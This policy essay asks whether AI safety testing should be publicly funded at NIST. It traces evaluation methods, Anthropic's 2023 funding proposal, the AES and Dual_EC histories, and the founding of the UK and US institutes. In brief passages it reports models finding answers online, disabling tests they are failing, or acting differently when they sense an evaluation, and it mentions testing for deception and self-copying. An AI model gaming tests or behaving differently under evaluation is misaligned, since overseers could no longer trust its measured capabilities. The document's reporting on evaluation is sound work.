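# Should governments fund AI safety work at a national standards body? The case, the mandates and the record

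## What a standards body does and what an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence models for risks. Governments began founding these institutes in 2023. Britain put its institute in a ministry, while the United States chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. People have disagreed ever since about whether a standards agency is the right place for this work and how much public money the work deserves.

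The American unit, the US centre for short, has had three names. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, which quotes the order, the new term covers the same technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so the centre's latest name can mislead.

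### How a measurement becomes a rule

When a laboratory reports how much lead it found in a toy's paint, the figure is useful only if a second laboratory, with other instruments and staff, would get nearly the same one. Measurement science makes this possible by providing common units, methods with known errors, and reference materials of known composition that laboratories can use to check their equipment. Under the section of the U.S. Code that sets out its work, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), NIST keeps the national standards of measurement and develops methods for testing materials, equipment and systems.

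"Standard" can also mean a document in which manufacturers, buyers and scientists agree how to make or test something. A voluntary standard binds nobody until a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Testing establishes whether a product meets the standard. Certification is a third party's written assurance that it does, and accreditation is a check on whether a laboratory is competent to judge. Under regulation, the state requires people to comply and can penalise those who don't.

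A voluntary standard can become a legal requirement, as one for American toys did. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes F963, a safety specification for toys meant for children under 14. Cristal Standards, a site on product rules, describes it as a voluntary consensus standard, and for years toymakers could lawfully ignore it. Congress made it compulsory through section 106 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and a regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), now applies it.

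ASTM keeps revising its toy standard, and the law provides for that. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) allowed the 2023 edition to replace the previous one as the mandatory standard and updated the terms on which the commission accepts accredited outside laboratories. The commission can also fill gaps in the standard. The 2023 edition has no specific performance requirements for neck floats, the inflatable collars that babies wear in water, so the commission issued its own rule, *Mandatory Toy Safety Standards*.

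Purchasing can make a standard binding without legislation. Even if Congress had never acted, a chain of toy shops could have required F963 in its supply contracts, and a city buying toys for its nurseries could have written it into the tender. Some of NIST's publications have become binding this way. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, which contractors must implement under federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. It suggests the same could happen to a guide to securing AI data centres, which NIST issued in draft in 2026 as voluntary advice.

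### NIST's legal position

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, and its director reports to the Secretary of Commerce. NIST calls itself a "non-regulatory federal agency" on an older general-information page, and IEEE's *NIST*, an engineering society's profile, confirms that it neither regulates industries nor enforces standards. Most of its statutory functions involve helping others, such as assisting industry with measurement methods, advising government, and cooperating with private bodies on voluntary standards. The section that lists these functions does not give NIST the power to make a company hand over a product for testing.

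Congress went further on cyber risks to critical infrastructure and restricted what NIST may do. Since 2014 the law has barred NIST's director from requiring specific solutions or products in this work. It also bars government agencies at every level from using the information that companies share for it to regulate anyone. This protection makes it easier for companies to be frank, but it covers only the cyber work. An AI developer that wants the same assurance must find it elsewhere, for instance in an agreement with the US centre.

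People who want NIST to protect the public and people who want it to help industry can both cite its statute. The U.S. Code's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists public safety, commerce and technological progress among the things that depend on measurement, and then discusses helping private firms profit from advanced technology.

Congress funds NIST through annual appropriations. In American budgeting, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme up to a certain sum, and an appropriation is a law that provides the money. A bill that authorises millions for AI testing may therefore provide no money. An older NIST page attributes the agency's resources for the 2012 financial year, $750.8 million, to that year's appropriations act. A unit inside NIST depends on the annual appropriation and, if Congress doesn't specify an amount for it, on how NIST divides the total.

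The phrase "national standards body" can be ambiguous outside the United States. In Britain, the British Standards Institution (BSI) writes standards, while the National Physical Laboratory is responsible for measurement. NIST is mainly a measurement institute, and federal law directs it to favour standards from private consensus organisations when it coordinates what agencies use. Funding AI safety at NIST would therefore mostly mean funding measurement. Anyone making the same proposal in Britain would first have to specify which of the two organisations they meant.

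### What an AI evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are technical measures a developer uses to try to stop users from getting harmful help. Two public documents describe how to run the most common kind of evaluation, in which software grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first, a draft the US centre released in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, released the second, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. Both are voluntary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports the draft's caution that such tests suit structured tasks with checkable answers and work less well where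 judgement is subjective or people take part.

Testers first need access to the model. They can send questions to a model already on sale as any customer would, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. Next they decide exactly what to measure and choose relevant tasks.

A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about procedures that could serve a good or a bad purpose. The company Scale AI built it in partnership with the US centre, which chose the subject, and published it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

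The test is meant to shed light on "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Accuracy on written questions is indirect evidence of uplift. A direct study would give one group the model and another only an ordinary web search, set both the same task, and subtract the second group's success rate from the first's. The international network left such studies out of its guide. In November 2026 the US centre published a draft on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

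A model's score is more precise when the test has more questions. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 67% on 600 questions, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points and the 95% margin is about four points either way. A gap of two or three points between two models may therefore be due to chance.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model may do badly because it misread the instructions or had too little time to reason, so testers reword prompts and change settings. The risk is that they tune the prompts to the same questions they later use for the reported score. As a rule of thumb, the network recommends exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the other 20–30% untouched for the final result. With a 600-question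 test, that would leave only 120 to 180 questions for the score, and the margin of error would widen to seven or eight points. Larger test sets reduce this problem but cost more.

The scoring rule matters as much. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five has an average score of 20%. If testers instead count the problem as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The average is more relevant to an office that needs a right answer every time, while the ten-attempt score is more relevant to someone worried about a criminal who can keep trying.

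A usable report gives the model version, the settings, the scoring rule, the margin of error and whether the safeguards were on. Testing a model also raises problems that testing toy paint does not. Models sometimes find the answers online or disable a test they are failing, and they may act differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. The network therefore also wants testers to keep full logs and read them.

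A standards laboratory can publish its method for testing toy paint without making the test less useful. An AI test may lose its value once published, because developers can train the next model on the questions. Scale withholds the DualChem data for this reason. In July 2026, NIST began a separate programme that, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, runs models on hidden datasets.

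All this makes testers depend heavily on the developer, who decides whether they see a model before release, and in what form. If the safeguards are on, a test of dangerous chemistry may record little except refusals. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement describes the improvements that follow testing as "voluntary".

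Testers don't need permission to evaluate models that anyone can download, although a faulty installation can lower a model's score. For other models, the developer wants to keep its model confidential and the tester wants to do the same with its questions. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre began working in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

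### Payment, host and mandate

Arguments about NIST and AI safety often conflate three questions: whether the public should pay for the work at all, which body should host it, and what its mandate should say. The case for public funding depends on what companies, charities and private testers would do without it, and on whether anyone would trust the result. The choice of host depends on skills, access and independence. The mandate depends on which harms the body should look for and whom it should serve.

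A person can support generous public funding for AI safety work but think NIST is a poor place for it, or like NIST as the host but object to what its centre now has to do. NIST's inability to compel companies bears on whether it should host the work, not on whether testing deserves public money. DualChem shows that the answer to who should pay can also differ between parts of the work. A private company built the test, while Scale's own head of policy insisted that analysis and policy decisions belong to government.

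The host is the organisation that houses an institute and controls its staff, budget and publications. A standards agency has measurement skill and routinely works with industry, but it usually has no power to compel companies. An institute in a ministry is close to political decisions and exposed when politicians change their minds. A security agency can handle classified threats but will publish less. A regulator can demand information and act on a bad result, which may make companies guarded about what they volunteer. A university or research institute has scientific freedom but little official authority. An independent statutory body is created by its own act of the legislature, and a minister cannot easily redirect or close it.

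### Safety, security and innovation

Mandates use the words "safety", "security" and "innovation" loosely. "Safety" is the broadest term and covers harm to people from misuse, from malfunction, or from a system that acts outside its developer's control. "Security" can mean protecting AI systems against attackers, as in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 plan for software agents that act on a user's behalf. It can also mean national security, the protection of a country against hostile uses of AI, which is the sense that applies to the testing agreements of May 2026. "Innovation" means that industry develops new products and people adopt them, often with the aim of national advantage. The agent initiative, for example, pairs "industry-led" standards with the aim of American dominance in the technology. An agency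 that must both promote an industry and protect the public from it has a dual mandate.

The same piece of work can fit under all three words. Scale's partnership with the US centre began in February 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The partnership's chemistry test appeared twenty months later, when the centre's name included "innovation" but not "safety". A study of whether hiring software discriminates would fit a broad safety mandate but has no obvious place in one that covers only national security.

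## The case for a standards agency, from NIST's earlier work to the funding proposal of 2023

### Anthropic's request to Congress

In April 2023, seven months before the US centre opened, Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, asked Congress to fund more work at NIST on measuring AI. It published its argument in a blog post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), and its figures in a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023).

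Anthropic reasoned that a government can't apply a safety threshold unless it can tell whether a system meets it. In 2023 nobody could do that reliably, because developers could not predict everything an open-ended model would do and the field had no widely agreed methods for assessing the risks. NIST had more than a century of experience in measurement and had already tested some AI systems, so Anthropic called it the natural place for the work. But the agency lacked money. By Anthropic's reading of the budget documents, Congress had not fully met a NIST request for AI funding since the 2020 budget, and staffing had been flat since the start of 2022.

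Anthropic recommended giving NIST $15 million more than in the 2023 financial year and 22 more posts, which would have doubled its AI staff. NIST had already requested $5 million and about 11 posts of that increase, so Anthropic was proposing to add $10 million and about 11 posts. These sums were small even for NIST. The administration's plan for 2024 gave AI just under $40 million of the agency's $1.6 billion, according to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*.

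The memo's largest proposal was a voluntary testbed for language models, which NIST would run. Developers could use it to find risks before release and to compare their systems with the best available. Anthropic also wanted NIST to catalogue existing evaluations and investigate whether they were scientifically valid.

Anthropic stood to gain from the proposal. Trusted public tests help a company that markets itself as safety-focused, and a voluntary testbed would have imposed no obligations on it, while others were calling for a new regulator or a pause in AI development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, admitted in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that such a proposal from a company like his was "a little weird". He argued that without public money, industry alone would drive measurement because industry was paying for it. Anthropic also described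 the funding as a complement to audits and legislation.

Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it. Groups with no model to sell have backed the same spending. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress in its *Policy Recommendations* (2025) to fund NIST's $47.7 million AI request in full. Anthropic later asked for more than a voluntary scheme. According to Peter Wildeford's summary in a comment on *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), the company wanted the institute to stay in the Commerce Department and wanted testing before release to become compulsory once models reached ASL-3, a danger level in its own safety policy.

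### Why a test method may need public money

The economic argument starts with public goods, which are "nonrival" (one person's use leaves as much for everyone else) and "nonexcludable" (the provider can't keep people from using them). Private investors tend to supply too little of them because they pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. A published test method is close to being a public good.

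Suppose a reliable test for some dangerous capability costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $2 million to each of 20 developers. Together they would gain $40 million, but none would spend $10 million to gain $2 million. They could split the bill at $500,000 each, but each would gain more if the other 19 paid. A government can solve this problem by developing the test and giving it away. NIST has done this in AI before, with modest ambitions. It compiled databases of handwritten characters, from which researchers made MNIST, a dataset that Anthropic credits with helping to drive progress in computer vision in the 1990s.

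AI tests fit the theory of public goods less well than encryption or weights and measures do. Test questions are partly rival because they lose value once a developer has trained on them. The method, scoring rules and advice on avoiding errors are closer to pure public goods, so a public tester can publish them and keep the questions secret.

Developers also know more about their models than buyers do. Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots to hospitals, and one spends an extra $5 million on making its product safer. If the hospitals can't see the difference, they won't pay for it, and the careful company has higher costs but can't charge more. A credible test lets the hospitals identify the safer product and pay more for it. The same difficulty held back encryption in the 1990s. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (2018), a study for NIST by Leech,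 Ferris and Scott, lists the lack of independent validation among the reasons that customers doubted the value of stronger encryption.

Most developers publish their own measurements, but rivals have little reason to trust the results. The developer chooses the test, the prompts and the scoring rule, and any of these choices can make its model look better than it is. A body with nothing to sell can apply the same rule to everyone. Leech and colleagues call NIST an "honest broker" for its part in standards committees where companies' interests conflict.

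These arguments support public funding for test methods more strongly than they support the idea that voluntary testing will keep the public safe. Well-informed buyers will avoid a model that harms them, but someone who wants to make a weapon may prefer the model that scores worst on safety. A developer may release that model if the people harmed are not customers and cannot sue. Better measurement helps a government see the danger, but someone other than the standards body has to act on it.

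### The encryption competition

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the case where this reasoning has worked best. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The previous federal standard, DES, dated from 1977 and used 56-bit keys, of which there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. By 1999 a network of almost 100,000 personal computers could find the right one in 22 hours. Several private alternatives existed, but none had won general acceptance, and companies were devising their own incompatible systems.

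The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, had influenced the design of DES and left some of its changes unexplained. Many people outside government therefore suspected a hidden weakness. Cryptographers later concluded that one set of changes had made DES stronger, though the shorter key had made it weaker.

So NIST chose the replacement through an open contest. In September 1997 it invited candidates worldwide. Each had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and be available royalty-free. NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 at a public conference in 1998. Cryptographers then tried to break each other's designs and published what they found, while NIST's staff measured speed and memory use. NIST cut the field to five in 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, designed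 by two Belgian researchers. Three of the other finalists had a higher security rating, but NIST judged Rijndael's security margin adequate, and Rijndael was faster and needed less memory.

NIST published the Advanced Encryption Standard on 26 November 2001. Federal law required only federal agencies to use it, but companies adopted it too, and by 2020 more than 5,700 implementations had passed official conformity tests. Smid (2021), who led the work at NIST, describes it in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* as a joint effort of government, industry and academia.

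Leech and colleagues tried to estimate the value of AES by asking organisations what they would have done, and spent, without it. Based on 74 responses, the benefits were 29 times NIST's costs. Extrapolating to all 169 organisations in the survey raised this to 70 times the costs, which Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, quotes as $127 million in present value. Extrapolating further to the wider economy gave benefits of 1,976 times the costs, or about $250 billion.

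The spread between 29 and 1,976 shows how much the result depends on the extrapolation. NIST paid for the study, and respondents had to imagine two decades without a standard they were using. NIST nonetheless called $250 billion a "minimum" in the headline of its press release. Bruce Schneier, a security expert whose cipher, Twofish, had been a finalist, wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality. The 29-to-1 estimate is the safest to cite, but even that comes from an exceptional project, with a net benefit of $844.5 million in 1996 values, compared with a median of $48.5 million for 12 other NIST projects.

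NIST's AES competition had advantages that AI safety work lacks. Everyone roughly agreed on what a good cipher should do, every candidate was public, and an expert who broke one could prove it. Nobody in 2023 could have written equally exact requirements for a safe language model, and outside experts can't study an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

### Face recognition and the two frameworks

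Anthropic's precedent for its testbed was the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST has run in various forms since 2000. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen and publishes the results under each developer's name. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Much of that gain came from the field's adoption of deep neural networks, so the test was not the only cause, but it did give buyers a reliable ranking.

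The tests also revealed a harm that developers had little reason to publicize. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. Others showed much smaller gaps, so buyers could choose a better product. But a police force could still buy a worse one, and companies did not have to take part. Amazon, which was then selling face recognition to police, did not submit its system to the study.

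NIST's face recognition testing is the closest parallel to AI safety testing, because NIST was measuring a product's behaviour and didn't need an agreed standard first. But judging whether a chatbot's chemistry advice would really help a poisoner is far harder than scoring a face match, which is either right or wrong.

President Obama called for the Cybersecurity Framework in an executive order in February 2013, and NIST published it a year later after a series of public workshops. It sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and refers organisations to existing standards for each. Companies could use as much or as little of it as they liked, and many used it. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it to manage their cyber risks.

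With the framework, NIST showed that it can get industry to agree on a common vocabulary within a year. There is much less evidence that the framework reduced the number of successful attacks. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that most of the agencies responsible for critical sectors had no way to determine how far companies had adopted it.

NIST followed the same pattern for AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, three months before Anthropic's proposal. Organisations that follow it make clear who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), work out where a system might cause harm ("map"), assess the risks ("measure")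 and decide what to do about them ("manage").

Like its predecessor, the AI framework has acquired some legal weight. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations. But the framework contains no test that a model could pass or fail, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. NIST acknowledged in the framework that people did not yet agree on reliable methods for measuring AI risks. Anthropic wanted Congress to fund the development of such methods.

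### Dual_EC and NIST's independence

Dual_EC, a random number generator, damaged NIST's reputation as a neutral technical body more than anything else has. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers use an algorithm to turn a small secret into a long stream of random-looking bits. Someone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, which defeats most of the encryption however strong the cipher is.

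The NSA contributed Dual_EC, a random number generator, to an industry committee that included NIST, and NIST included it in its own guidance in 2006. The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Points on the curve can be added together, and sP means the sum of s copies of P. Calculating sP is easy, but working back from sP to s is practically impossible. The generator outputs most of one coordinate of sQ and takes its next secret number from a coordinate of sP.

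The NSA supplied the points P and Q. If it knew a number d for which P = dQ, it could take a piece of output, fill in the few missing bits by trial and error to recover sQ, and multiply by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result would reveal the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The output would still look secure to everyone else.

NIST had two warnings. By 2005 it knew, through the industry committee, that a trapdoor of this kind was possible. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased and failed statistical tests of randomness. Discarding more bits from each output would have removed the bias and made the trial-and-error step impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST allowed users to generate their own points, but it recommended the NSA's and required products to include them to pass official validation.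 When Schneier described the possible trapdoor in *Wired* in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the Dual_EC generator. It removed the generator in *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) and completed the revision in June 2015, almost ten years after the first warning. More than 50 validated products had implemented Dual_EC, and some versions of a library from the company RSA used it by default. Threatpost reported a secret $10 million contract between RSA and the NSA over the generator. RSA has denied knowingly adopting a flawed algorithm.

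NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how it made cryptographic standards. The board recruited seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, and adopted its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, in July 2014. One of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, concluded in the report that Dual_EC very probably contained an NSA trapdoor. He thought NIST had believed otherwise in good faith, but blamed it for deferring to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST's staff told the panel they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

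Felten traced this deference partly to staffing. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, and its few cryptographers divided their time among many projects. The law also required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take a dispute over a planned standard to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce and ultimately to the President, and NIST could not act until they settled it. Felten thought people might have read this as an NSA veto. A 2010 version of the agreement dropped the escalation procedure but kept a joint review of planned standards before publication.

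VCAT recommended that NIST hire more experts, document its decisions openly, and seek changes to its legal duty to consult the NSA wherever this stopped it from working independently. NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, as long as it could assess and reject that advice. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) listed credibility and neutrality among NIST's main assets. The review was limited because it lasted only a few months, nobody from the NSA attended the main meeting, and the NSA was still deciding which of its messages to NIST the panel could see.

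In response, NIST (2015) directed another $6 million to cryptographic work, promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and began revising its agreement with the NSA. It also created an appeals procedure, but people could use it only to complain that NIST had not followed its own process, not to raise technical objections to a standard.

Dual_EC is evidence that an agency should not be trusted just because it sets standards. It also supports part of Anthropic's case, since better funding would have let NIST employ someone able to challenge the NSA. But money alone would not have been enough, because NIST already knew about the trapdoor risk and kept the algorithm. Any small testing unit that relies on a security agency for expertise faces the same danger, so the NSA's role in AI testing in 2026 matters.

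### Objections to a standards agency

People who doubt that NIST should host AI safety work often object first that it is slow. NIST recognised in 1993 that DES was becoming vulnerable, announced the AES project in January 1997 and published the standard almost five years later. Other bodies then took years to write AES into their own standards, most of which appeared between 2005 and 2009. AI developers can replace their leading models several times over a similar period. NIST concedes that competitions are "lengthy and resource intensive".

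This is a strong objection to waiting for a formal consensus standard before testing anything, but it has less force against testing itself. NIST could run face recognition tests repeatedly without committee approval for each one, and it produced the Cybersecurity Framework in a year. A host agency that publishes provisional methods and revises them can move faster than one that aims for a lasting standard, but it will have less agreement on its methods and make more mistakes.

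The science may also have been too immature to standardise. Anthropic itself said that the field lacked agreed methods. An early standard can do harm if developers optimise for a bad test and buyers mistake a good score for safety. It can also be hard to retire. NIST told the VCAT panel that a withdrawn cryptographic standard may stay in use for a long time.

However, much of the work Anthropic proposed comes before standardisation. A field learns what it can safely standardise by checking whether existing evaluations measure what their designers claim. The fact that the science is immature is a reason to fund that research and to label its products as provisional. It does not show that the research belongs at NIST, and a university could do much of it.

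NIST's lack of expertise is a harder objection to answer. If 22 more posts would have doubled its AI staff, it had only about 22 people working on AI, while the leading developers employed hundreds and owned far more computing power. The extra $15 million would have been a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Dual_EC showed the risk when a standards body knows much less than a participant with its own agenda.

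Testers can evaluate a model without training one, just as a crash-test laboratory can test cars without building them. They need access to the model, enough computing power to run the tests, and staff who know what problems to look for. During the AES contest, NIST made up for its small staff by getting cryptographers around the world to attack the candidate ciphers. An AI testing body can use outside expertise too, but the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that made it. NIST would have needed its own specialists to question those employees, and it would have had to compete with the same companies to hire them.

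That dependence makes it easier for industry to dominate, because taking part in voluntary standards work requires time and money that large companies have and most civic groups and small firms don't. Felten's account of the Dual_EC committee shows how a participant can get its way even without a majority. He wrote that standards committees run on compromise and will often accept a proposal from one determined member if it seems harmless. Some companies had also started building products around the draft, and their investment became an argument against changing it.

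NIST has some defences against industry influence. It decides what goes into its publications, so it can listen to a committee and still refuse what the committee wants. Publishing every comment lets readers see who asked for what. In the face recognition tests, NIST controlled the data and the scoring, which limited what developers could influence. None of this helps if a company threatens not to take part. An agency that runs voluntary tests always has some reason to keep participants content. If industry influence is the main worry, a body with legal power to demand access has a clear advantage.

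Perhaps the public doesn't need an official body. Universities, charities and private laboratories can write tests, and they have sometimes done better than NIST. Outside researchers exposed both flaws in Dual_EC while NIST was defending it. One agency or company would also find it harder to mislead several independent groups that check each other's work.

But those researchers could not remove Dual_EC from the standard. Federal approval had put the generator into products, and it stayed there until NIST withdrew that approval. Some private ciphers of the 1990s were good, but without official backing none became the common choice until NIST organised a contest. Official backing spreads a method faster than a university can, whether the method is sound or faulty.

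The work can also be split so that taxpayers fund a shared test method and developers pay for checks on their own products. NIST does this for encryption products. It writes the test methods and accredits private laboratories, and companies pay for the testing. Leech and colleagues put the total cost of a typical certificate at $50,000 to $100,000. In 2023, NIST could not yet do the same for AI because it had no method reliable enough for two laboratories to test the same model and reach the same verdict.

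## The first two institutes, November 2023 to 2024: Britain's in a ministry, America's inside NIST

Britain and the United States presented their institutes at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The American government put its institute inside NIST, as Anthropic had hoped. The British government already had a testing team in a ministry and made it permanent.

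### A start-up inside the British government

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the team in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. In June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce and gave it the same authority to make decisions quickly. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. To limit conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures including giving up personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them.

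The chair could go straight to the Prime Minister, but he could not spend money freely. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose most senior civil servant was responsible for its accounts. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was renamed that September, said that the Treasury's usual spending controls applied and that DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for its work.

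Its main advantage was in hiring. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had interrupted his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, with members from DeepMind and Microsoft. Ollie Ilott, a senior Downing Street official, became its director. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth's second progress report, put the combined experience at 150 years. That measure makes a team look strong, since a few senior people can account for most of the total, but DSIT had started with only one frontier AI researcher.

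The institute still could not match what companies paid. Jade Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*. UK AISI now advertises technical jobs with a "technical talent allowance" on top of the civil-service base salary. Despite a direct line to Downing Street, its staff also had to overcome bureaucracy to build "a startup inside the government", according to an early UK AISI progress report.

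The Taskforce also had close links with the security services from the start. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Sunak's government argued that only governments could test AI for some national security risks, because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for government testing, but it doesn't favour a ministry over a standards agency with access to the same knowledge.

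### What Britain's institute could do

On 2 November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Technology Secretary Donelan called the change a move to "a more permanent structure". The institute's mission, set out in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) by her Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would do this by testing models, carrying out research and sharing information.

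The institute was to test whether AI systems could help people with weapons or cyberattacks, how strong the systems' safeguards were, and whether people might lose control of a system, for instance because it deceived them or copied itself. Its testing also covered social harms such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy. In its research, the institute was to take up work that companies and universities were neglecting, such as addressing the problem of testers underestimating what a model can do and developing tools that regulators could use to check compliance.

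The institute had no power to act on what it found. The ministry said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It also could not compel companies to cooperate. Leading developers had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, and the ministry hoped they would extend the promise to the institute.

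The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that those jobs stayed in DSIT when the testers moved to the institute. The testers therefore no longer had to promote the technology, but the Technology Secretary was still responsible for both testing and promoting it, so the dual mandate had moved from the Taskforce to the minister.

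### What Biden asked NIST to do

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to extend NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its advice on secure software to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. By the same deadline, NIST had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

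All of this was guidance, but the order also had a compulsory part. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defence, to make companies developing the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department. They had to disclose their training plans, their red-team test results, and how they protected their model weights. The weights are the numbers that determine a model's output, and a thief would need them to run a copy.

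Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The Secretary of Commerce, not NIST, had the power to demand these reports, but companies would have to report the results of tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidance. This would have made a voluntary NIST method part of a legal duty, as happened with its security controls for federal contractors. This part of the order required developers to hand over information but not to let the government test their models.

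NIST released a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models on 26 July 2024, the last day of the 270-day deadline. Besides the institute, the work involved NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which coordinated the guidance that the order required, according to the agency's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024).

### The American institute and its consortium

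The order's instructions to NIST did not mention an institute, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced one at the Bletchley summit on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, especially evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks.

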